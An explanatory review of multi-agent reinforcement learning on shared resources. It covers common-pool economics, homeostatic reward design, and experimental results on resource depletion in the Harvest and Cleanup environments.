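# Shared resources in multi-agent reinforcement learning: can stability-based objectives prevent runaway consumption?

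## What do "shared resource", "runaway consumption" and "stability-based objective" mean?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. If agents are rewarded for each unit of a resource they obtain and all draw on the same supply, they may use it up and end up with less than if they had held back. Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons and have studied it in fisheries and pastures. Software agents could run into the same problem with computing capacity or stored energy.

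One proposed remedy is to reward an agent for keeping some quantity within a range rather than for every additional unit it takes, much as an animal's body regulates its temperature or blood sugar. This is meant to make the agent stop taking more once it has enough. Whether it works depends largely on how the terms are defined, because "runaway" can mean at least three different failures and "stability" at least three different properties.

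### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at a given moment, such as the number of fish in a lake. The agent chooses an action, such as how many fish to catch. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

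A task may go on indefinitely, so "total reward" needs some care. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of the same reward today; with γ = 0.90 it counts for about 12%. For a resource that regrows slowly this number matters a lot, since the gain from taking too much arrives at once and the cost arrives later.

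Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the single-agent model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, which leaves no proper place for other learners. He proposed using an older model from game theory, the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule by which the next state depends on all the agents' actions, and a separate reward for each agent. Littman worked out only the case of two players with exactly opposed interests, and noted that this case leaves out cooperation. A shared resource needs the wider "general-sum" version, in which the agents' rewards can add up to any amount. For example, four people fishing one lake can all do well or all go hungry.

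The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to let each one learn alone. An independent learner uses only its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained their agents this way, each seeing only a window of the map around itself. They acknowledged that the method breaks the Markov assumption. The other agents are learning too, so an action that earns a high reward early in training may earn a low one later in what looks like the same situation. They accepted this because they wanted to describe the behaviour that emerges among self-interested learners, not to find the best learning rule. An independent learner's reward also excludes its neighbours' losses, which affect it only if they change what it can collect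 itself.

### Four agents and one stock

A shared resource here means what economists call a common-pool resource. Many users can draw on it, keeping any of them out is difficult, and each unit that one user takes is lost to the others. Perolat and colleagues list fisheries, groundwater, grazing pastures, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit as examples. A radio broadcast does not qualify, because an extra listener leaves no less of it for the others. The difficulty of keeping users out also matters, because an agent that could fence off a lake would own a private good and bear all the losses from overfishing it.

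Renewable resources of this kind have a stock (the fish in the lake) and a flow (the new fish each season), and the size of the flow depends on the stock. The standard description is the logistic growth rule:

growth = rS(1 − S/K)

Here S is the current stock, K is the capacity, or the most the environment can hold, and r sets how fast the resource renews itself. The factor rS rises with the stock because more fish produce more offspring, while the factor (1 − S/K) falls as the stock approaches capacity and crowding sets in. Growth is therefore zero when the lake is empty or full. It peaks in between, where its slope with respect to S, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero. This happens at S = K/2, where growth is rK/4. This growth is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take each period without shrinking the stock.

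Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, supply convenient numbers. In their simulation four agents draw on a common energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours, and in one of their conditions r is 0.733. The maximum sustainable yield is then 0.733 × 60 / 4, or 11 units a round, at a stock of 30. Each agent uses 10 units at night and has a surplus of 7.25 by day, which leaves 2.75 to find elsewhere. Four times 2.75 is 11, so demand exactly matches the best the reserve can do. (Their agents are language models and not trained reinforcement learners, but the arithmetic of the reserve is the same for either.)

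Without the full simulation's private batteries and wear on the reserve, the case is a very small Markov game. The state is the reserve's stock, S. Each of the four agents chooses an amount to take. The next state is S plus growth minus the total taken, and in the simplest version each agent's reward is the amount it took. If the requests add up to more than the reserve contains, the simulation scales them all down by the same proportion.

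Suppose the reserve starts at 30 and each agent takes 3 units a round instead of the sustainable 2.75. Together they take 12, one unit more than the reserve regrows. The stock falls slowly at first, and after five rounds it is still above 24, with growth down only from 11.0 to about 10.6 units a round. But each loss of stock now reduces growth, which makes the next loss larger. After ten rounds the stock is under 15. In the thirteenth round the agents try to take 12 units, but fewer than 9 remain. By then they have taken about 153 units in total, compared with 143 for a group that took 11 a round. After one more round the restrained group's total is higher, and it stays higher.

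A group has much less room for error when the stock is below the halfway mark. Growth is 8.25 units at a stock of either 45 or 15, so a group could in principle take 8.25 units a round at either level. If a bad round lowers the stock slightly from 45, growth rises and the stock climbs back. The same drop from 15 reduces growth, and the stock keeps falling unless the agents cut back. Sustainable use still does not require a full reserve, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note.

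Not every test environment follows the logistic rule, and they differ in whether an exhausted resource can recover. In the game that Perolat and colleagues built, agents collect apples that grow back faster when more uncollected apples lie nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game resets. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes a grid world in which food regrows more slowly as it becomes scarce and stops regrowing once it is gone. But *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a set of simple long-running tests for language models, uses a resource that always regrows by at least one unit, even after an agent has taken everything. Exhausting it leaves an agent worse off, but the agent can recover.

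### Three failures that go by the name "runaway"

Runaway consumption, broadly defined, is resource use that continues or grows past the point where it serves the agent's stated objective or the group that depends on the resource. This definition covers quite different failures.

The failure in the worked example is collective overdraw. Each agent takes only a quarter of a unit more than it needs, so none is greedy in the ordinary sense. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call such over-appropriation self-defeating, because the agents that protect their supply now are the same ones that go short later. They attribute the failure to the cumulative effect of many withdrawals, each harmless on its own, so someone examining one agent's decisions one at a time could miss it. A lone agent can also ruin a stock that it has to itself, but it can then fix the problem by changing its own policy, which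 a single member of a group usually cannot do.

Over-accumulation is a failure of one agent. For example, an agent that needs 2.75 units a round takes 8 and stores the rest each time. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the pattern as driving a quantity "far beyond its useful value". A likely cause is a reward that stays the same for every additional unit, so the agent never has a reason to stop. This can happen when an agent is alone and resources are plentiful, where it may do little damage. When the stock is shared, hoarding leaves less for the other agents.

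An agent can also escalate even when this takes it further from its stated target. For example, an agent told to keep a battery near 10 units, and rewarded less when the charge strays far from that level, might charge it to 12, then 15, then 20, losing reward as it goes. Pihlakas and Kuriakose count pushing a quantity out of its target range as a form of runaway behaviour, and separately list an accelerating form, in which the agent's actions keep getting larger. They designed their tests so that the action with the highest reward is also the one the designer wants. This rules out the familiar explanation for bad behaviour in reinforcement learning, that the agent has found a loophole in its reward. The fault must lie in how the agent learned or how it chooses actions.

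These failures can occur together, and an observer could not tell from a graph of a falling stock which one was responsible, but they may well need different remedies. A reward that specifies how much is enough directly addresses the cause of over-accumulation. It could do little about collective overdraw if several modest needs add up to more than the stock regrows. In that case, the agents need a way to coordinate or a limit on their total consumption. If an agent already disregards the target in its reward, stating the target more carefully seems unlikely to fix the problem. Different training, or a limit the agent cannot override, seems more promising.

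### Three properties that go by the name "stability"

In much of the technical literature, stability is a property of the learning process. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify two focal points among the many goals proposed for the field: stability of the agents' learning dynamics, and adaptation to the changing behaviour of other agents. Stability here means, roughly, that the policies settle down during training instead of continually changing in response to one another. Engineers have good reasons to want that, but it doesn't determine what the policies do to the resource. Four agents can settle on taking 3 units each, whether or not the resource can sustain it. A stability-based objective, by contrast, concerns what the reward measures.

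Some rewards favour small or predictable change. In the harvesting test of Pihlakas and Kuriakose, the agent earns reward for what it harvests, but when a harvest differs from the agent's running average by more than one unit, it receives a penalty of half a point for each unit beyond the first. This discourages large swings and probably makes the agent easier for others to plan around, but it does not protect the stock by itself. The four agents taking 3 units a round would receive no such penalty while they drained the reserve, because their harvests never change.

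The sense of "stability-based objective" most relevant to runaway consumption is a target range. Pihlakas calls an objective homeostatic when the agent loses reward for having either too little or too much of something, so that a plot of reward against quantity looks like an upside-down U. The idea is modeled on biology, where an animal needs water but can also die from drinking too much. Work closer to physiology, such as *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), gives an agent several internal variables, each with its own set-point. The distance between the agent's internal state and those set-points is usually called "drive". The target is often a band rather than a single value. Pihlakas and Kuriakose penalize the agent only when it is more than 10 units above or below the target.

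Homeostasis is easily confused with diminishing returns. A homeostatic reward falls once the agent has more than a certain amount, whereas under diminishing returns each further unit still adds some reward, though less than the last. For example, if reward follows the logarithm of the amount collected, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much reward as going from 20 to 40, and the agent can keep gaining by collecting forever. Pihlakas uses homeostasis for needs with a natural limit, such as food and drink, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals, such as collecting gold.

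A designer also has to choose which quantity the target range applies to. It could be the common stock, with all four agents rewarded when the reserve stays near 30 units. Or it could be the agent's own condition, such as the charge in its private battery. Pihlakas's food and drink tests set targets on the agent's own condition. An agent with a full battery then has no reason to take more, which removes one source of pressure on the reserve. But its reward doesn't depend directly on the reserve, so a shortage lowers the reward only once the agent's battery starts to run down. By then, the stock may be well below the level at which it regrows fastest.

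## Why do agents rewarded for consumption exhaust a resource they share?

An agent that earns a point for every fish it catches would leave some to breed if it had the lake to itself and planned far enough ahead, because a larger stock means more points later. It starts to overfish when most of the resulting loss falls on other agents, when it gives later rewards little weight, or when it cannot tell how its catch affects the stock. A reward with no ceiling makes each of these problems worse, because another fish always earns another point. Economists worked out most of this argument for human fishers between 1954 and 1980. It applies fairly well to software, except that it assumes fishers who already understand the lake, which a learning agent does not.

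### Who pays for a catch

In 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island and found that landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that this kind of waste occurs because nobody owns the fish.

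In his model, the fish population falls as the catch rises, the catch is proportional to both the fishing effort and the population, and each unit of effort has a fixed cost. In an invented example, the population equals 4 minus the catch, the catch equals the number of boats times the population, and each boat costs 1 unit of fish to run. One boat lands 2 units and makes a profit of 1. A second boat raises the total catch only to 2.67, so it adds 0.67 and costs 1, which is a loss for the fishery as a whole. But the two boats split the catch evenly, so the second boat lands 1.33 and makes a profit. Half of what it lands comes out of the first boat's catch. A third boat brings the total to 3, or 1 per boat, which just covers costs. Entry stops there, with no profit for anyone and half as many fish in the water as with one boat.

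In Gordon's model, fishers end up poor but never wipe out the fish. His equations don't include how the fish regrow over time. Parent and colleagues credit the biologist Milner Schaefer with adding population dynamics three years later.

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the argument famous with the example of a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, which Hardin puts at nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herdsmen, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Even if the animal did 3 units of damage, one of ten herdsmen would bear only 0.3 and would still add it. Hardin credited William Forster Lloyd, who lectured in the 1830s, with the idea. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) has the same imbalance in its fishery model for learning agents. The agent that harvests keeps the revenue, but the smaller stock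 reduces everyone's catch for the same effort.

Hardin's herdsmen have no rules and no way to make them, but real communities often have both. According to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Elinor Ostrom's 1990 work showed that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, graduated sanctions and governance at several levels. The resource economist Bishop complains that his profession misread common property as a free-for-all, when institutions of common ownership have managed resources since prehistory. Karpoff (2021) makes the related criticism that Hardin blamed free will in a finite world and so turned to coercion, whereas Gordon and his successors had analysed property rights. In his later Econlib entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin himself wrote of an "unmanaged commons", which covers fewer cases.

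The narrower version often applies to artificial agents, because they can't monitor, communicate with or sanction one another unless a designer builds in those abilities. Without them, the agents' situation is much closer to Hardin's pasture than to the communities Ostrom described.

### A fishery whose users plan ahead

Neither Gordon's account of fishing boats nor Hardin's of the herdsman includes foresight. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) used a model of two countries fishing the same population to test whether foresight would solve the problem. Each country knows how the population responds to both their catches and takes the other's behaviour into account. The version below has n users.

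Let x be the stock, on a scale where an unfished population settles at 1. Each user i takes cᵢ and gets a reward of log cᵢ. Whatever remains, y, grows into the next period's stock:

next stock = y^α, with α between 0 and 1

A depleted stock recovers faster when α is smaller. Users discount the future by a factor β for each round of fishing and regrowth, just as γ discounts each step in reinforcement learning.

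The derivation begins with the value of a stock to one user. Suppose everyone always takes a fixed share of whatever stock there is. If today's stock were larger by some factor, today's catch would be larger by that factor, the next catch by that factor to the power α, the one after by the power α², and so on. Taking logs turns the powers into multiples, so log x enters today's reward once, the next reward α times and the one after α² times. With discounting, the value of a stock x is

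V(x) = A log x + B, where A = 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + … = 1/(1 − αβ)

and B is a constant that does not affect the choice.

Now consider one user deciding how much to take. It maximises log c + βV(y^α), which is log c + αβA log y plus a constant. One more unit of catch adds 1/c to the reward now and, by reducing y, takes αβA/y from the value of the future. At the best choice these are equal:

y = αβA × c = [αβ/(1 − αβ)] × c

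So each user wants the amount left in the water to be a fixed multiple of its own catch. Since all n users are alike, each catch is (x − y)/n. Substituting this for c and solving for the share left unharvested gives

y/x = αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ)

A joint planner, who maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, does the same calculation with the group's total catch in place of c and gets y/x = αβ, the same result as a single owner. A fish left in the water raises future value equally for all n users, but an independent user counts only its own part. This accounts for the entire difference between the planner and independent users. It is the same fraction Hardin described, except that these users foresee every consequence of what they do.

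With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, αβ is 0.475 and the multiple is about 0.9. The planner leaves 0.9 fish for each fish the group takes, while each independent user is content if 0.9 fish remain for each fish it takes itself, however many the others take.

The stock is steady when x = (share left × x)^α. For α = 0.5, this makes the steady stock equal to the share left. The total catch is then the stock times the share harvested:

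| Who decides | Stock, β = 0.95 | Total catch, β = 0.95 | Stock as β → 1 | Total catch as β → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planner | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Two independent users | 0.311 | 0.214 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Four independent users | 0.184 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Ten independent users | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.083 |

Four independent users eventually catch about 40% less per period than they would under the joint plan, although they catch more at first. Starting from the planner's stock of 0.475, they take 0.387 in the first period, compared with 0.249 under the plan. In the second period they take 0.241, slightly less than the plan would give them, and after four periods their total catch is also lower.

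### Why diminishing returns and patience do not cure it

Users with a log reward overfish despite diminishing returns because they never reach a point at which they have enough. Suppose instead that none of the four had any use for more than 0.06 units a period. Together they would want 0.24, just under the 0.25 that the fishery can supply indefinitely. If the stock began above 0.4, it would settle at 0.6 with everyone satisfied, and no user would gain by taking more. If each user needed 0.07, their combined demand would exceed what the fishery can sustain.

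Patience does even less. The right-hand half of the table lets β approach 1, so that users care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Four users then hold the stock at 0.200 instead of 0.184, while the planner's stock is 0.500. Put differently, four users with a discount factor of 0.95 treat the stock as a single owner with a discount factor of 0.37 would. A designer who saw only the falling stock might well diagnose short-sightedness and raise the discount factor, with little to show for it. (Patience does suffice in the energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulate, but there an agent gains nothing from energy beyond its needs.)

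One user's restraint conserves little of the stock. If one of the four cuts its share of the stock from 20% to the 13% that the joint plan would assign it, the others find more fish and take more. Once they have adjusted, less than a quarter of the fish it gave up are still in the water.

Discounting alone can still exhaust a resource. This doesn't happen under the growth rule above, because a small stock regrows so quickly that the fish never die out. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) also considers a stock that grows by a constant percentage of what remains. Under joint planning, users leave a share β of the stock each period, and two independent users leave β/(2 − β). For β = 0.95, these shares are 95% and about 90.5%. If the stock grows by 8% a period, it expands by 2.6% a period under the joint plan and shrinks towards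 zero under independent use. If it grows by only 4%, even the joint planner runs it down, because the fish left in the water multiply too slowly to make up for the discounting of future catches. Above roughly 10.5% growth, the stock survives under both arrangements. A stock can therefore decline because of impatience or divided ownership, depending on how fast it grows.

The exact numbers in these results depend entirely on Levhari and Mirman's convenient formulas, but the direction of the effect seems more robust. In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007) prove that an additional user raises the share of the stock that the group takes, for every game of this type with a single equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share. Their result also covers random growth. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and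 game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) models a fish population that grows logistically and spreads through space, and finds an equilibrium in which the total catch falls towards zero as the number of players increases. The table shows the same decline, from 0.249 with a planner to 0.076 with ten users.

The more important assumption is that users respond only to the current stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets them respond to past catches as well. Two users can then agree to fish moderately and threaten to return to independent overfishing for good if either takes too much. Amir and Nannerup give the values of α and β for which this threat is strong enough to hold both users to the joint plan. It is strong enough at α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, and by the same calculation it is also strong enough for four users. Patience therefore matters a good deal once agents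 can detect overuse and retaliate.

Amir and Nannerup also find that users who commit in advance to a fixed schedule of catches arrive at the joint plan without threats. If the others cannot respond to a larger stock by fishing more, whoever leaves a fish gets the whole benefit of leaving it. A reinforcement learning policy normally reacts to what the agent observes instead of following a fixed schedule. An agent that learns to take more when it sees more fish gives the other agents less reason to leave any.

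### What a learner cannot see

In Levhari and Mirman's model, users overfish even though they know how the stock regrows and how their rivals behave. A learning agent starts without this knowledge and has to infer the effect of its catch from what happens afterwards.

Suppose four agents fish the same stock and explore by varying their catches at random, independently and by similar amounts. Each agent's choices then account for only a quarter of the variation in the remaining stock, or one fortieth if there are forty agents. An agent might hold back when the others happen to take a lot, observe a smaller stock, and wrongly learn that holding back shrinks it. The benefit of holding back also arrives late, after the stock has regrown and the other agents, which are still learning too, have acted again.

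Sometimes an agent cannot see how much of the resource is left. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* notes that computing the best level of fishing effort requires observing the fish stock, which is not always realistic, and it does not assume that its learning agents can do so.

This difficulty is separate from the question of who bears the harm. Rewarding each agent for the whole group's catch would make it count the harm to others, but the agent still couldn't tell from that reward which part of the harm it had caused. Learning could even become harder, because each agent's reward would now also vary with everyone else's exploration. Even an agent that understood its effect on the stock perfectly would still overfish if its reward included only its own catch.

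### How ordinary reward choices recreate these conditions

A designer who trains all the agents decides whose gains and losses count, how much the future counts and whether the reward ever stops rising with consumption. Changing the reward does much less to fix what the agents don't know, which depends more on what they observe and how they train. The designer usually can't change how fast the resource regrows or how agents trained by someone else behave. Several common design defaults push towards overuse.

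The simplest reward is a fixed number of points per unit collected. This is harmless in the long run when the resource has a sole owner. In the fishery above, an owner with a fixed reward per fish would maintain the same stock of 0.475 as one with a log reward. With several users, the fixed reward removes a deterrent to exhausting the stock. A log reward makes a period with no catch infinitely bad, so users always have some reason to preserve the stock, whereas an agent with a fixed reward per fish loses only the points it would have earned from the lake.

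Designers often give these points only to the agent that did the collecting. This is the natural choice if each agent is meant to learn from its own actions, and it gives clearer feedback than a group reward would. But it also recreates the incentive in Hardin's pasture, since the reward counts the agent's full catch and leaves out what the others lose because of it.

The discount factor is easy to misjudge because it applies to each simulation step, and a resource may need many steps to recover. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. If the fishery took 100 steps to regrow, β would be 0.37, and an agent alone on the lake would let the stock fall to about 0.18, about the same level that four independent users reach with β = 0.95.

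Short episodes have a similar effect. Levhari and Mirman solved their model by starting with a single period, in which the users divide the entire stock among themselves, and then adding earlier periods one at a time. Antoniadou and colleagues extend this procedure to other games. Under this procedure, a sole owner with α = 0.5 and β = 0.95 leaves nothing in the last period, 32% of the stock in the second-to-last, 41% in the third-to-last and 45% in the fourth-to-last, approaching the long-run figure of 47.5%. In a long episode, this final rush affects only the end. But if the simulation runs for 1,000 steps and the stock takes 500 to regrow, the whole episode lasts two periods, and stripping the lake is close to optimal for the problem the designer has set. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot time the rush as precisely, but it still never experiences the later shortage.

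Designers often combine several goals into one reward by adding them up with weights. Say an agent earns one point per unit of food and one per unit of water, and it can gather either 10 units of food or 5 of water in a given time. Gathering only food earns 10 points, while dividing the time equally earns 7.5. Every agent with this reward will gather food, and none has a reason to stop when it has plenty.

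Adding a conservation term to the sum has the same problem. If an agent gains 1 point per fish and receives a one-off penalty of 0.5 for each fish by which it reduces the stock, it still gains 0.5 points overall from each fish, so it maximises its immediate reward by taking them all. If the penalty is above 1, it does so by taking none.

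## What have trained reinforcement learners done in shared-resource environments?

Groups of agents trained to collect as much as they can from a common supply usually learn to exhaust it, though a single agent with the same learning algorithm can learn to hold back. In the best-known experiment, from 2017, the group's harvest eventually recovered, but mainly because the agents had learned to remove one another from the game. Reruns from 2026 reproduced the depletion much more reliably than the recovery.

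### The apple field

The game that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind takes place on a grid of squares. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam, and it earns one point for each apple it picks up. Apples regrow at random on empty spots. The chance depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
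|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

The waiting times apply if the nearby apples stay where they are. After 1,000 steps, the episode ends and the field returns to its initial state.

This rule can make the last apple in a patch worth far more than one point. Suppose one apple remains beside five empty spots, all within range. At each step there is about a 5% chance that at least one apple regrows, so an agent that leaves the last apple alone waits about 20 steps for a second one. If it takes the apple, nothing grows there again until the reset. A lone agent can wait without losing the apple, but in a crowd another agent will probably take it first, and the one that waited gets nothing.

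Agents can reduce crowding with the beam, which is five squares wide and removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target loses harvesting time, and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming.

Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent took the action with the highest estimate except when it acted at random to explore, which it did all the time at first and 10% of the time by the end. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the discount factor was 0.99.

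Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone, on a small map where a player moving at random sometimes takes every apple. Its returns rose steadily and it approached the best possible policy, so the algorithm can learn restraint when a single agent bears all the consequences. For the group they used a larger map, designed so that one agent could not clear it but several together easily could. The two experiments therefore differ in the map as well as the number of agents, but this probably matters little, since the lone agent learned restraint on a map where it could have used up its own supply.

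### Four measures of a group

In a group, an agent's own score is a poor guide to how the others are doing or what is happening to the apples. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures, which later work on the game has largely kept. For N agents in an episode of T steps, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i and tᵢ the average step at which it collects its apples. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

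Efficiency: U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

Equality: E = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ)

Sustainability: S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

Peace: P = (NT − total steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T

Efficiency is the group's harvest per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one of N agents earns everything, so with four agents the lowest possible score is 0.25. Peace is the average number of agents in play. If each of twelve agents is hit after every 50 steps of play and spends a third of its time out, peace is 8.

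The sustainability metric, S, needs the most care because it measures the average time step at which agents eat and doesn't account for what they leave behind. Over 1,000 steps, a steady harvest scores about 500, while a group that strips the field evenly over the first 100 steps scores about 50. But a group that waited 900 steps and then stripped the field evenly over the last 100 would score about 950.

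Equality also has limits as a measure. It is 1 even when all agents are equally poor, and it ignores the order in which they get their share. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two to ten learners compete for one prize each round. With three or more learners, a similar fairness score based on totals stayed above 0.92 out of 1, even though the learners took turns less regularly than agents that moved at random.

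Papers scale their metrics differently, so absolute values are hard to compare. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) divides the total harvest by the number of agents instead of the number of steps. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides peace by the number of agents, giving a share between 0 and 1.

### Depletion, then a violent recovery

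The agents in the 2017 experiment went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, they wandered and picked up apples they came across. The field stayed full, and efficiency was close to its peak. Firing the beam brought the agents no benefit, so they soon stopped using it and the peace measure rose.

The agents were also getting better at finding dense patches of apples. From about episode 900 they harvested so quickly that the apples had no time to regrow, and efficiency and sustainability dropped sharply. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as when the agents acted at random. In a typical episode from this phase, no apples were left by about step 500.

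Around episode 1,500 the trend reversed. Agents learned that hitting a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began to do it when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their starting levels.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller effective population. An agent that is out of the game for 25 steps picks no apples, which gives them time to regrow. A run without the beam supports this explanation. Its agents were perfectly peaceful, but their final sustainability was considerably lower, and they often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

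The recovery still left the group with a lower average return than it could have had. Perolat and colleagues mixed trained policies that used the beam with trained policies that did not, in different proportions. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent got a higher return by using the beam whatever the others did, so self-interested agents would all end up using it. Yet the average return was highest when seven of the agents did not use it.

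### Territories and walls

Wu summarises the 2017 result as sustainability through exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. That is mostly right, but one follow-up experiment suggests that exclusion can also make restraint worthwhile. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. This agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock of apples there. It held back from collecting them all, but it could expect to collect the ones it left. The other eleven agents stripped most of the remaining area and earned less.

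It had effectively become the sole owner of its territory. The outcome was not good for the group, because most of the group was shut out of the only well-managed patch.

Walls made such territories easier to hold. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents, all with beams, on four maps. Two maps had walled regions, each with a single entrance, and on one of these maps apples grew more densely in one region than in the others. The third map had extra entrances, and the fourth had no inner walls. Inequality was greater on the single-entrance maps, where agents could easily keep others out. There, the first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but they never did on the map with one richer region. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

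### Harvest, Cleanup and Melting Pot

The apple game became a standard test, usually called Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) introduced a second, Cleanup, in which apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Some agents must clean the river without reward, whereas Harvest requires agents to limit how many apples they take. An agent in Cleanup can therefore do harm simply by eating apples while others clean.

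Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests released in 2021 and extended in 2022, includes Cleanup and several versions of Harvest. It also tests how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners. In the Open version of Harvest, all agents share one field. In the Closed version, the apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room. In the Partnership version, each room has two entrances, so two agents are needed to guard it.

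Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt these tasks to run on graphics processors, with somewhat different layouts. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, using recent experience. In one condition each agent earned points only for its own apples. In the other, every agent was rewarded for the whole group's harvest, which gives a rough idea of what the environment can yield. The mean returns were:

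| Task | Own harvest rewarded | Group harvest rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, Open | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest, Closed | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest, Partnership | 69 | 342 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 970 |

Self-interested agents left fewer than two apples on the map on average in all three versions of Harvest, compared with roughly 18 to 24 under the group reward. The rooms hardly helped them, although walls had allowed some agents to prosper in a 2017 experiment. One possible reason is that all agents in the main training runs shared one policy network, so none could learn to guard a room before the others did. Territories had formed that way in the 2017 experiment.

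Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on the two rewards. In the Open version, a single self-interested agent severely cut the others' returns by taking the last apple of each patch. The Closed version withstood one such agent but not several, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other. An agent in Harvest did better with the restrained policy if all the others were restrained too, but lost that advantage once some were not. This is encouraging for cooperation, but the test compared only two ready-made policies, and a third that took slightly more than the restrained one might have done better still.

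In Cleanup, apples grow only after at least three agents clean, and once enough of them do, another agent earns more by eating than by cleaning. Self-interested learners often never get enough agents cleaning, because they start with no apples to eat and cleaning alone brings no reward that would teach them to continue.

The zero in the table does not hold in every experiment. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five PPO agents that could see the whole Cleanup map, while those in *SocialJax* saw only their surroundings. The group collected an average of 248 ± 198 apples per episode (95% confidence interval), so some runs must have gone much better than others. Groups whose agents took one another's rewards into account collected more than 1,500 in the same game.

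### Do newer algorithms or larger groups change the result?

Caftory and colleagues repeated the 2017 Harvest experiment with DQN and saw the same depletion and later recovery. With PPO, their agents overharvested and never recovered, even after prolonged training and across a range of settings. DQN stores past experience and keeps learning from it, whereas PPO discards experience after a few updates. Caftory and colleagues suggest that this may trap PPO agents, because once all of them are greedy, they collect experience only of greedy agents in a depleted field.

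That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu's DQN agents did not recover either. Ten agents trained without an added social signal peaked early at about 67 apples each, then declined to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. These figures are averages over ten training runs. The beam in this version still removed rivals for a time. Agents also rewarded for their reputation collected more than 110 apples each, so the field could have supported a much larger harvest. Differences in the map, the exploration schedule or the network could explain why the agents did not recover, but nobody seems to have isolated the cause.

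Mohamed and colleagues found the most extreme depletion when they trained seven PPO agents in Harvest. Together the agents collected 211 apples per episode, with very little variation between runs, and the average apple was eaten at step 46 of 1,000. If the agents ate at a steady rate until nothing was left, the field was bare before step 100. The best group in the same experiment, whose members received a share of one another's rewards, collected 744 apples. The beam in this version takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target but doesn't remove anyone from the game, so the agents could not have recovered as the 2017 group did, by reducing the number of harvesters.

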